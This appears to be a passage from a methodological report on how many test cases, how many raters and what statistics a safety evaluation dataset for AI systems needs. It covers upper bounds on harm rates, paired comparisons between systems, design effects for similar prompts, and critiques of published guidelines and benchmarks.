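# How many test cases, sources, raters and held-out items a safety evaluation dataset needs before and after release

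## What a safety evaluation dataset measures and what its release means

A safety evaluation dataset is a set of test cases for an AI system, with a rule for scoring what the system does. Testers use it to estimate how often the system behaves harmfully. Most test cases are prompts, such as a request for help with a fraud or a question about a dangerous dose of medicine. Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that every major AI laboratory now publishes such results before it deploys a new model, and regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence.

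The builders of such a dataset must decide how many cases to write, how many independent sources to draw on, how many people should check the scoring and how many cases to hide from developers. No official body has set one minimum for all uses. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but adds that there is no "magic number". *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives no figure. It refers evaluators to power analysis, which calculates how many cases a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices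 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which invites comments on a NIST draft, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

China has come closest to setting fixed numbers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks. An appendix on test methods calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum of 20 or 50 for each risk, and for testing the model on at least 1,000 of them. The appendix is labelled "for Reference", and the standard mainly concerns public services that can sway opinion in China. Its numbers would be little help in testing for a rare and serious harm, because a model could give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass.

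No single minimum size works for every safety evaluation dataset, because the right size depends on the claim someone wants to make, how rare the harm is, and how serious a mistake would be. IMDA gives the example that a medical diagnosis app and a general customer enquiry app need different levels of accuracy.

### From a prompt to a harm rate

IMDA compares this kind of test to a school exam. The AI system is the student, the dataset is the question paper, the metric is the marking scale, and the evaluator is the teacher who marks the answers.

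An imaginary team wants to know whether a chatbot gives risky medical advice. It writes 60 templates, each a question with a gap, such as "I missed yesterday's dose of ___. Can I take two today?" The team fills each gap in ten ways, with different medicines or symptoms, to make 600 prompts, and puts each prompt to the chatbot once, in a fresh conversation. Under the scoring rule, an answer is harmful if following it would put a person at serious risk of injury. A judge, which may be a person or another AI model, uses this rule to mark each answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The harm rate is the number of 1s divided by 600. Here the judge finds no harmful answers, so the rate is 0 out of 600.

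In this example, "the chatbot" means the underlying model together with its developer's standing instructions, any filters on inputs or outputs, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary between attempts. Changing any of these creates a different system, for which the old result may no longer hold. Kaur points out that the rate also changes if testers change how they try to draw out the harm, the scoring rule, the kind of threat they have in mind or how they sample prompts, even though the model stays the same.

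The scoring rule alone can greatly change the measured rate of unsafe answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran five public safety benchmarks (standardised tests, each with its own prompts and scorer) on 13 openly available models. They generated each answer once and scored it with all five scorers. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer marked 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that looks like an answer, while the scorer that gave 12% checks for specific harmful detail. Changing the scorer also affected the unsafe rate more than changing the prompt set did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that comparison suggestive because it covers only 13 models.

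Suppose a chatbot warns against taking a double dose of a medicine and then explains what an overdose does to the body. A strict scorer might mark the explanation as harmful, and a lenient one might let it through. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who develop safety benchmarks, makes the general point that harm depends on norms and context in a way that correctness often does not. Four grams of paracetamol a day is an ordinary maximum for a healthy adult but could injure someone with liver disease.

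The judge is also an imperfect stand-in for the rule, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The team testing the chatbot wants to know how often its answers break the team's rule, but has only a count of the answers the judge marked as breaking it. If the judge misses subtle dosing errors, that count may be 0 out of 600 even though some answers broke the rule.

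### Sampling error, reliability and validity

The 600 prompts are a sample of the far larger number that patients might have typed. A different 600 would have given a somewhat different result by chance, which is called sampling error. If a chatbot gives harmful advice on exactly 1% of all prompts of this sort, the expected number of harmful answers on 600 unrelated prompts is six, but anything from 2 to 11 would be unremarkable. If the true rate were 0.1%, the test would find no harmful answers about 55% of the time.

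A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for this luck. With 6 harmful answers out of 600, the measured rate is 1% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%. The 95% means that if testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh prompts, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

When a test finds no harmful responses, testers report an upper bound, the highest harm rate still compatible with the result. For 0 out of 600, the 95% upper bound is about 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.5%, only about one in twenty 600-prompt tests would find no harmful responses, and at higher rates even fewer would. The bound assumes that the 600 prompts are unrelated. The ten variants of a template are related, so 0.5% is too low for the medical dataset.

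*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Reliability means getting the same result when a measurement is repeated. The team could check it by putting the 600 prompts to the chatbot again next week, or by having a second judge mark the same answers, and seeing whether the count stays at zero. Validity means measuring what one set out to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. The 97% scorer gave near-maximum unsafe rates on the other benchmarks' prompts too, so it was highly consistent but almost no use for telling a safe model from an unsafe one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". The rule is precise and any two judges would agree on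 it, but it has nothing to do with safety.

Adding prompts reduces sampling error but does not improve validity. If a judge misses dosing errors, it will miss them at the same rate in 6,000 answers as in 600.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

"No harmful answers in 600" describes the result of one test. People usually want to claim more: that the chatbot does or does not have a fault, that its harm rate is below some limit, that it is safer than another chatbot, or that its users will be safe.

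**One failure is enough to show that a fault exists**, provided the testers can reproduce it and so rule out an error by the judge. They don't need statistics on the harm rate. Kaur puts the strength of the evidence at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a failure in a system without the fault. If that chance is 1%, the finding is 100 times as likely from a system with the fault as from one without it. A clean result is very weak evidence that the fault is absent, because a chatbot that fails very rarely would also pass nearly every time.

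The same failure may be weak evidence about how often failures happen, and can even be evidence that they are rare. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that produces one harmful answer, and compares two possible true rates, 1% and 0.5%. A 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers on average, and getting only one is nearly seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. A tester could truthfully report both that the chatbot can give dangerous advice and that the test makes a low harm rate more plausible.

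**The harm rate lies below a limit.** The team has to name the limit, preferably before it sees the results, and test enough cases for the upper bound on the harm rate to fall below it. Once the limit is set, the team can easily calculate how many cases it needs. Whether a bound of 0.5% is good enough depends on the use. If patients send the chatbot 10,000 such questions a day, a harm rate of 0.5% would mean 50 harmful answers a day.

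Showing that one system is safer than another generally takes far more test cases than showing that a system's harm rate is below a limit. Suppose one chatbot gives no harmful answers to 600 prompts and a second gives three to the same prompts. If the two were equally safe, three harmful answers would still all come from the same chatbot about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that they differ. By Kaur's calculation, 299 unrelated prompts with no failure are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% for one system, while a test with an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each system.

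The two rates must also measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would not make that comparison valid. Testers make the same mistake if they ask one chatbot each question once but ask the other ten times and count any failure, or if they score the two chatbots with different judges.

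**Users will be safe.** This is the claim most people care about, and the dataset alone cannot support it. If the chatbot answers single questions in English well but gives dangerous answers late in a long conversation, none of the 600 prompts would reveal the problem. Kaur argues more generally that if a system's failures all occur in situations the test prompts hardly cover, and real users spend nearly all their time in those situations, the system could pass the test cleanly and have almost any harm rate in use. Inferring that users will be safe from the test results requires a linking assumption, a reason to think that the test prompts resemble real ones in the respects that matter.

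Some evidence suggests that this assumption often fails. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 143 (68%) of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use isolated single exchanges. But patients ask follow-up questions, leave things out and come back the next day. Harm also depends on whether they follow the advice, which no set of prompts can measure.

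### Releasing a dataset and deploying a system

In this report, "release" means publishing a version of a dataset, and "deployment" means making an AI system available to users. The two are easily confused because "release" is also a common word for deployment. IMDA's guide, for example, describes deployment as the step at which a developer releases an application to its users. Different people usually decide on release and deployment, and at different times. The team with the 600 medical prompts might release them in March, and two years later a company the team has never heard of might use them in deciding whether to deploy its own chatbot. A company can also deploy a chatbot after testing it on prompts that nobody ever releases.

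A dataset release can be provisional or production. A provisional release is for trial and comment. Outsiders can look for ambiguous prompts, missing topics and bad scoring, but nobody should use the scores to make decisions about a real system. A production release is one whose scores are meant to support such decisions. A version number does not show which kind a release is, or even that the dataset has been released. For example, according to IMDA, by January 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons had published results from version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark but not the benchmark itself, and was still developing version 1.0.

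The distinction between a provisional and a production release matters because the same mistake can do more harm in a production release. For example, the scoring rule for the medical prompts might pass answers that recommend a dangerous drug combination. The team can correct this in a provisional release, but in a production release the error might already have contributed to a decision to release a chatbot to patients.

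Results from even a sound production release go out of date. IMDA calls testing before deployment a "snapshot" because the underlying model can drift and the users can change, and it recommends repeating the tests after any significant change to an application. If the chatbot's developer switches to a new model in September, the clean result from June applies only to the old model, and someone has to run the 600 prompts again.

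## How many test cases to write

Ruling out a harm rate of 1% in one system takes 299 prompts, and distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 3,679 prompts per system. Both numbers come from standard formulas, which also work for other harm rates.

The formulas assume that test cases are independent, meaning that a system's result on one prompt does not help predict its result on another. Related prompts, such as the medical team's variants of one template, require a separate correction that usually raises the number of cases needed, so the figures below are best read as minimums.

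### Putting a limit on one system's harm rate

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to a share p of all the questions that patients might type. The chance that it answers one randomly chosen question harmlessly is 1 − p. For independent questions these chances multiply, so the chance of a clean result on n questions is

(1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing no harmful responses to 600 questions is about 0.2% if the harm rate is 1%, and 55% if it is 0.1%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% but only weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

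The upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 600 cases this is 0.498%, the "about 0.5%" of the running example.

The rule of three puts the upper bound at roughly 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The rule gives 0.5% for 600 cases and 10% for 30 cases, where the exact answer is 9.5%. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on what doctors can conclude when a small trial produces no bad outcomes.

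| Cases, all answered harmlessly | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |
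| 30,000 | 0.01% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% |

To plan a dataset, a team picks the harm rate p it wants to rule out and calculates how many cases would keep the chance of a false clean result under 5%. The number is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Kaur gives 299 cases for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, so each tenfold fall in the harm rate takes about ten times as many cases. Cutting the chance of a false clean result from 5% to 1% takes only about 1.5 times as many. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the number rises from 2,995 to 4,603.

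### Leaving room for a failure

A test with exactly 299 prompts fails if even one answer is harmful. A chatbot with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still fail about 26% of the time.

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the upper bound to tests that do find failures. If the test found k failures, the bound is the harm rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer would be 5%. On 600 cases, one failure gives a bound of about 0.79%, two give 1.05%, three give 1.29% and six give 1.96%. (The interval of 0.4% to 2.2% for six failures in the previous section reaches higher because it is two-sided, so it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

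To keep the bound under 1%, a team needs 299 cases if it will accept no failures, 473 if it will accept one, and 628 if it will accept two. The larger tests are much less likely to fail a good system. The chatbot with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass the three tests about 74%, 92% and 97% of the time, while a chatbot with a harm rate of 1% would pass each of them about 5% of the time. For most teams, the one-failure test seems worth the extra 174 cases.

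The team has to choose the number of cases and the number of permitted failures before it sees any results. Suppose it runs 299 prompts, finds one failure, then adds another 174 and applies the one-failure rule. A chatbot with a 1% harm rate can now pass in two ways, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the team keeps adding prompts whenever it doesn't like the result, the bound soon means very little. Kaur proposes that developers register their target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance, as drug trials do.

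### When the harm is too rare to count

For rare and very serious harms, the required number of cases becomes impractical. A clean result on 100,000 independent cases would give an upper bound of 0.003% on the harm rate, but few teams could write or score that many good cases. Kaur treats 100,000 as the feasible maximum and sets a stricter requirement than an upper bound, which is that a clean result must be at least twice as likely from a system with half the harm rate as from one with the full rate. No feasible benchmark can meet this requirement for harm rates below about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000. For such harms, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

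One alternative is to find a better way of drawing out the harm. Kaur imagines an expert attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign does not succeed, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts with no failures, assuming the unsafe system would fail on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%. The campaign's success rates are invented for illustration. In practice, someone would have to measure the first by attacking a model known to have the fault, and the second is even harder to estimate. The campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

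### Singapore's guideline

IMDA's suggested minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic is small by these standards. If the model passes all the prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5% for 30 prompts and 5.8% for 50. A medical chatbot that passed 50 prompts could still be giving harmful answers to one question in 17. The suggested 100 to 200 prompts for a wider topic give bounds of 3% and 1.5%.

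The guideline is easier to defend as advice about coverage. IMDA lists it under "Topic Coverage", alongside advice to focus more on unusual cases when the risk is higher, and also wants datasets to stay small enough for people to review. Thirty prompts may well be enough to touch on the main ways a question about missed doses can go wrong, but they are far too few for a developer who has followed the guideline to claim that harmful answers are rare.

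Common practice exceeds the guideline. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a trial in which 16 specialist firms tested 17 real applications, in hospitals, banks and elsewhere. Most testers used a few hundred cases, partly because they had spent much of their time working out what to test. Two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Finding no failures in a few hundred cases would support an upper bound of around 1% on the failure rate.

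In a footnote, IMDA underestimates how many prompts testers need to detect rare failures. It gives roughly 10,000 per risk category to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but the correct number is about 92,100. At that failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 prompts is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so 10,000 prompts would detect the fault only about 63% of the time. IMDA's figure comes from a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, in the AI Verify Foundation report.

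The mistake probably arose because 10,000 prompts would produce one failure on average at a 0.01% failure rate. Even with that average, a test will often find no failures. The lowest failure rate that 10,000 prompts can detect with 99.99% confidence is about 0.09%, nine times the rate in the footnote. The correct number strengthens IMDA's argument that brute-force testing for rare failures may be impractical. The error would matter to a team that took the footnote as a target, ran 10,000 prompts, saw no failures and thought it had almost certainly ruled out a 0.01% failure rate.

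### Showing that one system is safer than another

Comparing two chatbots takes more test cases than measuring one, because chance affects both measured rates. Suppose one chatbot has a harm rate of 1% and another a rate of 0.5%. On 600 prompts, the first will produce six harmful answers on average and the second three, but either count could easily be two or three higher or lower. In about one test in five, the safer chatbot would produce at least as many harmful answers as the other.

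The usual formula for the number of cases per system, when each system gets its own set of prompts, is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The value z₁ sets the chance of finding a difference between equally safe systems. For a 5% chance, z₁ is 1.645 if the testers ask only whether the new system is safer (a one-sided test), and 1.960 if they also ask whether it is worse (a two-sided test). The value z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842.

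For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the part in square brackets is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, which gives 595. Multiplying by (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 6.18, gives the 3,679 prompts per system that Kaur reports for a one-sided test. A two-sided test needs 4,670 per system. It is usually better for testing a new version of a chatbot, because updates can make a system less safe.

Because the difference is squared, small improvements take many prompts to detect. Telling a 1% rate from a 0.75% rate would take about 17,200 prompts per system. Common harms need far fewer, with only about 340 per system to tell 10% from 5%.

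A single clean result is also weak evidence of improvement. Kaur compares how likely a clean result on 520 prompts is at harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. It is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it should barely change anyone's view of whether the developer has halved the rate.

### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur used this approach in July 2026 to check eight widely used safety test suites. For each one, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between a system with a harm rate of 1% and a system with half that rate, and counted how often a one-sided test detected the improvement. None reached 80% power. The detection rate was 14.9% for XSTest, the smallest suite (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400) and 22.6% for AdvBench (520). The highest rate was 59.3%, for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100 questions.

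The same suites were much better at ruling out a high harm rate in one system. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 cases needed to rule out a rate of 1% after a clean result. But a system with a harm rate of 0.1% would get a clean result 59.4% of the time on AdvBench and 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. When Kaur assumed a harm rate of 8% instead of 1%, half the suites had enough power to detect a halving of that rate.

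These figures depend on assumed harm rates, which Kaur took from sparse published estimates rather than measuring how often any system fails on these suites. Kaur applied the same rates to every suite, so only the number of cases differed between suites in the calculation, and the audit cannot rank the suites by quality. A system that fails on 5% of one suite's prompts would be much easier to study than the 1% scenario implies.

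The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts that Kaur counts are safe questions that test whether a system refuses too much. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and the 2,100 questions are a Chinese-language subset of it. Comparing the suites' sizes makes sense only because people cite all of them as evidence that a system is fit for use.

Another limitation is that Kaur's simulation may understate statistical power. It treats the two systems' results as independent, as if each had received different prompts. Testers usually give both systems the same suite, which can increase power considerably.

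### Giving both systems the same prompts

Some prompts are harder than others, so if two chatbots receive different prompts, one may look worse only because it got more of the hard ones. Giving both the same prompts removes that source of luck and requires nothing extra. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the results prompt by prompt wherever possible.

The comparison then depends only on the prompts where the systems differ. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for tests of video understanding, a question that both systems get right or both get wrong doesn't show which is better. McNemar's test uses this idea. If two chatbots are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that fails when only one does.

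In the earlier case, one system failed three of 600 prompts and the other failed none. The chance of three coin tosses all landing the same way is 25%. With five failures to none, the corresponding chance would be 6%, and with six to none, 3%. To show a difference at the usual two-sided 5% standard, a test therefore needs at least six prompts on which the systems differ, however many prompts it has in total.

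If d is the share of prompts on which exactly one system fails, the number of prompts becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the saving depends on how far the failures overlap. If they are unrelated, d is 1.49% and the number of prompts needed is again 3,679. If the other chatbot also fails on half of the prompts that the safer one fails on, d falls to 1% and the number to about 2,470. If it fails on all of them, d is 0.5% and the number is about 1,230. That last figure is slightly too low, because the formula is an approximation and the comparison would depend on six or seven prompts. An exact calculation gives about 1,340.

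The same overlap would increase the power of the suites in Kaur's audit. If the less safe system also failed half of the questions that the safer one failed, the power of the 2,100-question suite would rise from 59% to about 74%.

Evidence from ordinary benchmarks suggests that pairing often greatly reduces the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports 40 comparisons between five small open models on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). These models got a large share of the questions wrong, so the figures may not apply to rare harms. For a fall in the rate of harm from 1% to 0.5%, pairing can reduce the number of test cases at most about threefold.

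Even with pairing, a very small dataset can detect only large differences. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents' decisions about what they are authorised to do, uses 45 paired scenarios for each comparison. The smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power is about 18.5 percentage points if the two conditions differ on 10 of the 45 scenarios, and 42.4 points if they differ on all 45. That is adequate for the large effects in the benchmark's main claims, but a test of this size would miss most realistic improvements in a system that already fails rarely.

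### Planning a paired comparison

Nobody knows d in advance, but a small trial run can give a rough value. Without a trial, the cautious choice is to assume that the failures are unrelated and use the larger, unpaired number.

Kotawala warns about a common shortcut, which is to take a sample size from a standard formula and then reduce it to allow for the correlation between the systems. If the formula allows for the variation in only one system's results, the answer will be about half what it should be. In Kotawala's example, with success rates of 65% and 60%, the shortcut gives 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

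The number of test cases needed depends heavily on the planning assumptions. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), for example, compared chatbots with and without an added safety layer to see whether they responded properly when a user was at risk. The researchers planned for at least 197 risky conversations per model to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.20 in Cohen's h, which corresponds to a change from 50% to 60%, or from 1% to 4%.

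The sample size of 197 comes from (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.20². For a paired comparison, it is enough only if the results with and without the safety layer have a correlation of about 0.5 or higher. If they were uncorrelated, the study would need about twice as many. A sample of 197 is also only enough to detect a fairly large difference, and would be far too small to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

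Each additional comparison raises the number of questions needed. A team that tests 40 pairs of equally safe systems at the 5% level will find about two "differences" by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Kotawala calculates that for 40 comparisons this multiplies the required number of questions by about 2.1. Leaderboard operators who keep adding models and checking the results as they arrive need a similar increase, by a factor of about 2.15 on the largest test Kotawala studied.

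Many published rankings do not meet even the basic standard. Of Kotawala's 40 comparisons, 11 had too few questions to detect a gap of the reported size with 80% power, including every comparison with a gap of two percentage points or less. *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for these calculations, reanalysed another public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction. These were tests of ability, where failures are plentiful, and safety tests with few failures are likely to fall short more often.

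A team is wise to plan for more cases than the formulas give. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If the true standard error is twice what a team thinks, the team needs four times as many cases to reach the precision it planned for.

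### Error bars for small samples

The best-known formula for a confidence interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of rate × (1 − rate) / n. It relies on the fact that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve (the central limit theorem). Miller recommends this approach for evaluating language models.

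A confidence interval calculated from the standard error does not work when a test finds no failures. If the measured failure rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A team that found no failures in ten prompts would appear to have proved that its chatbot is perfectly safe.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on small samples. They picked true success rates at random between 0% and 100% and simulated thousands of sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

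Safety testers should expect larger errors than that, because harm rates tend to be close to zero. If a chatbot with a harm rate of 1% answers 100 prompts, it gives no harmful answers 37% of the time, and the supposed 95% interval is then a useless 0% to 0%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. With 600 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, it does so about 45% of the time.

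Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than it seems, since they accept the standard formula for tests with thousands of questions. But even thousands may be too few for safety tests, because whether the formula works depends on how many failures the test is likely to produce. With 3,000 prompts and a harm rate of 0.01%, the most likely result is no failures, and the formula then fails in the same way as it does on small tests.

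Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, does not help when all of the team's results are harmless. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from those results, so every new sample will also contain only harmless results, and the estimated uncertainty will be zero.

Standard software includes better methods that are easy to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which still gives sensible limits when the measured rate is close to zero, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all harm rates as equally likely. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too cautious because it is often wider than necessary.

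For a claim that the harm rate is below a limit, the exact method still seems the better choice. Its bound is guaranteed to be right at least 95% of the time, and excess caution is better than understating a danger. After a clean result on 600 cases, for example, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 0.45%, but a chatbot with that harm rate would get a clean result nearly 7% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow. The exact bound is 0.498% and the Bayesian one 0.497%.

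A difference between two systems' failure rates also needs an interval. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that language models fail to mention, uses the Agresti-Caffo method, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group before applying the usual formula. If one chatbot has no failures in 600 prompts and another has three, the interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the team cannot say which chatbot is safer. In the bias study, 17 of the 52 detected biases also had intervals that included zero.

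The Agresti-Caffo method treats the two groups as separate samples. When both systems have answered the same prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. More elaborate statistical models can also estimate how difficult each question is. NIST tried this with 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and reports that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. However, this approach requires results from many questions and more statistical expertise.

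Readers can apply any of these methods themselves if a developer publishes the number of failures and the number of cases, but developers often don't. Kaur looked at nine documents that leading AI developers had published about their models and found both exact numbers for only one harm rate.

### Several hazards in one dataset

A large dataset can include only a small sample of each hazard. Suppose the 600 medical prompts cover 12 hazards, such as overdoses, drug interactions and medicines in pregnancy, with 50 prompts on each. If the chatbot gives no dangerous answers, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.5% for the dataset as a whole, but 5.8% for each hazard. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers to 5% of questions about pregnancy, and to no others, would have about an 8% chance of passing the whole test.

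Bowyer and colleagues likewise argue that the total size of a benchmark combining many kinds of task does not justify treating each part as a large sample. Kaur also wants developers to report results separately for each category of harm. To rule out a harm rate of 1% for each hazard, the team needs 299 prompts per hazard, or 3,588 in total.

Even then, each of the 12 bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 12 hold, the team can make a simple correction and allow each one an error of 5% divided by 12. That takes 546 prompts per hazard, or 6,552 in total. A developer needs this correction to say that the chatbot is below 1% on every hazard, but a hospital that will use the chatbot only for questions about pregnancy doesn't, because it needs the bound for that hazard alone.

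The hazards do not need equal numbers of prompts, either. A team might accept a bound of 3% for advice that could cause a rash but insist on 0.1% for advice that could cause a fatal overdose. That would take about 100 prompts for the first and 2,995 for the second. Writing 50 prompts for each hazard puts too much of the effort into the minor ones.

If most of the prompts concern overdoses but few patients ask about them, the average harm rate over all prompts won't match the rate that patients experience. The team can report the harm rate for each hazard separately, or weight each hazard in the average by how often patients ask about it.

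### What small datasets do well

Small datasets are still good for finding common faults, which is usually the first thing a developer needs to do. If a chatbot fails on 10% of prompts of some kind, 30 such prompts will reveal the problem 96% of the time. If it fails on 5%, 50 prompts will do so 92% of the time. IMDA suggests starting with a small sample so that developers can find problems early, before they run a full test.

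Good test cases can be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues report that CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and checked by experienced lawyers, cost an estimated $2 million. In the Singapore pilot, 13 of the 17 groups said finding or producing suitable test data was a challenge. Fifty questions written by a hospital pharmacist who knows where chatbots go wrong may reveal more faults than thousands of prompts generated by a program.

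A small set works best when it concentrates on a suspected weakness. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10% of questions about one blood thinner, and one patient question in 1,000 concerns that drug. This fault then produces dangerous answers to 0.01% of all patient questions. A random sample of 600 patient questions would reveal the fault only about 6% of the time, because most samples would contain at most one question about the drug. Fifty questions about the blood thinner would reveal it more than 99% of the time.

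The concentrated test measures how often the chatbot fails on questions about the blood thinner, not the harm rate that patients experience. Five failures in 50 would not mean that 10% of all answers are dangerous. But if the team knows how often patients ask about the drug, it can convert one rate into the other. Suppose the developer fixes the fault, and the chatbot then gives no dangerous answers to 50 new questions about the drug. The upper bound on the failure rate for such questions is then 5.8%. Since they make up one question in 1,000, dangerous answers about the drug can account for at most about 0.006% of all answers. Establishing that limit by random sampling would take around 50,000 questions.

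## How to count similar prompts and repeated runs

The medical team's 600 prompts come from only 60 templates. If the chatbot wrongly approves a double dose of one medicine, it may well approve a double dose of another, because both prompts test for the same weakness. Ten variants of a template therefore give the team less information than ten unrelated prompts would, so the upper bound of 0.5% is too low.

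The size of the underestimate depends on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 (variants of a template are no more alike than any other prompts) to 1 (they all pass or all fail). Suppose the harm rate is 1% and ρ is 0.1. When one variant of a template fails, the chance that another also fails is about 11%, compared with 1% if the variants were unrelated.

### The design effect

With m variants per template, the standard correction is

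design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the factor by which the similarity of the prompts increases the variance of the measured harm rate (the square of its standard error). Each prompt in a group of m variants has m − 1 other variants, and each of these adds ρ times as much variance as the prompt itself. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would measure the rate equally well. For ten variants and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 600 prompts are equivalent to about 316 independent ones.

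A common shortcut is to put 316 into the formula for a clean result, which gives an upper bound of 0.94%. That is better than 0.5%, but it is approximate and, here, too pessimistic. The design effect describes how much the measured rate would vary if the team repeated the test with new templates, and the rate varies more when related failures occur together. But one failure is enough to make a result no longer clean, so it makes no difference whether a bad template produces one failure or four.

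A beta-binomial model calculates the chance of a clean result directly. It assumes that each template has its own harm rate, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%. If the average harm rate is μ, the curve has two parameters, a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The chance that all m variants of one template pass is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

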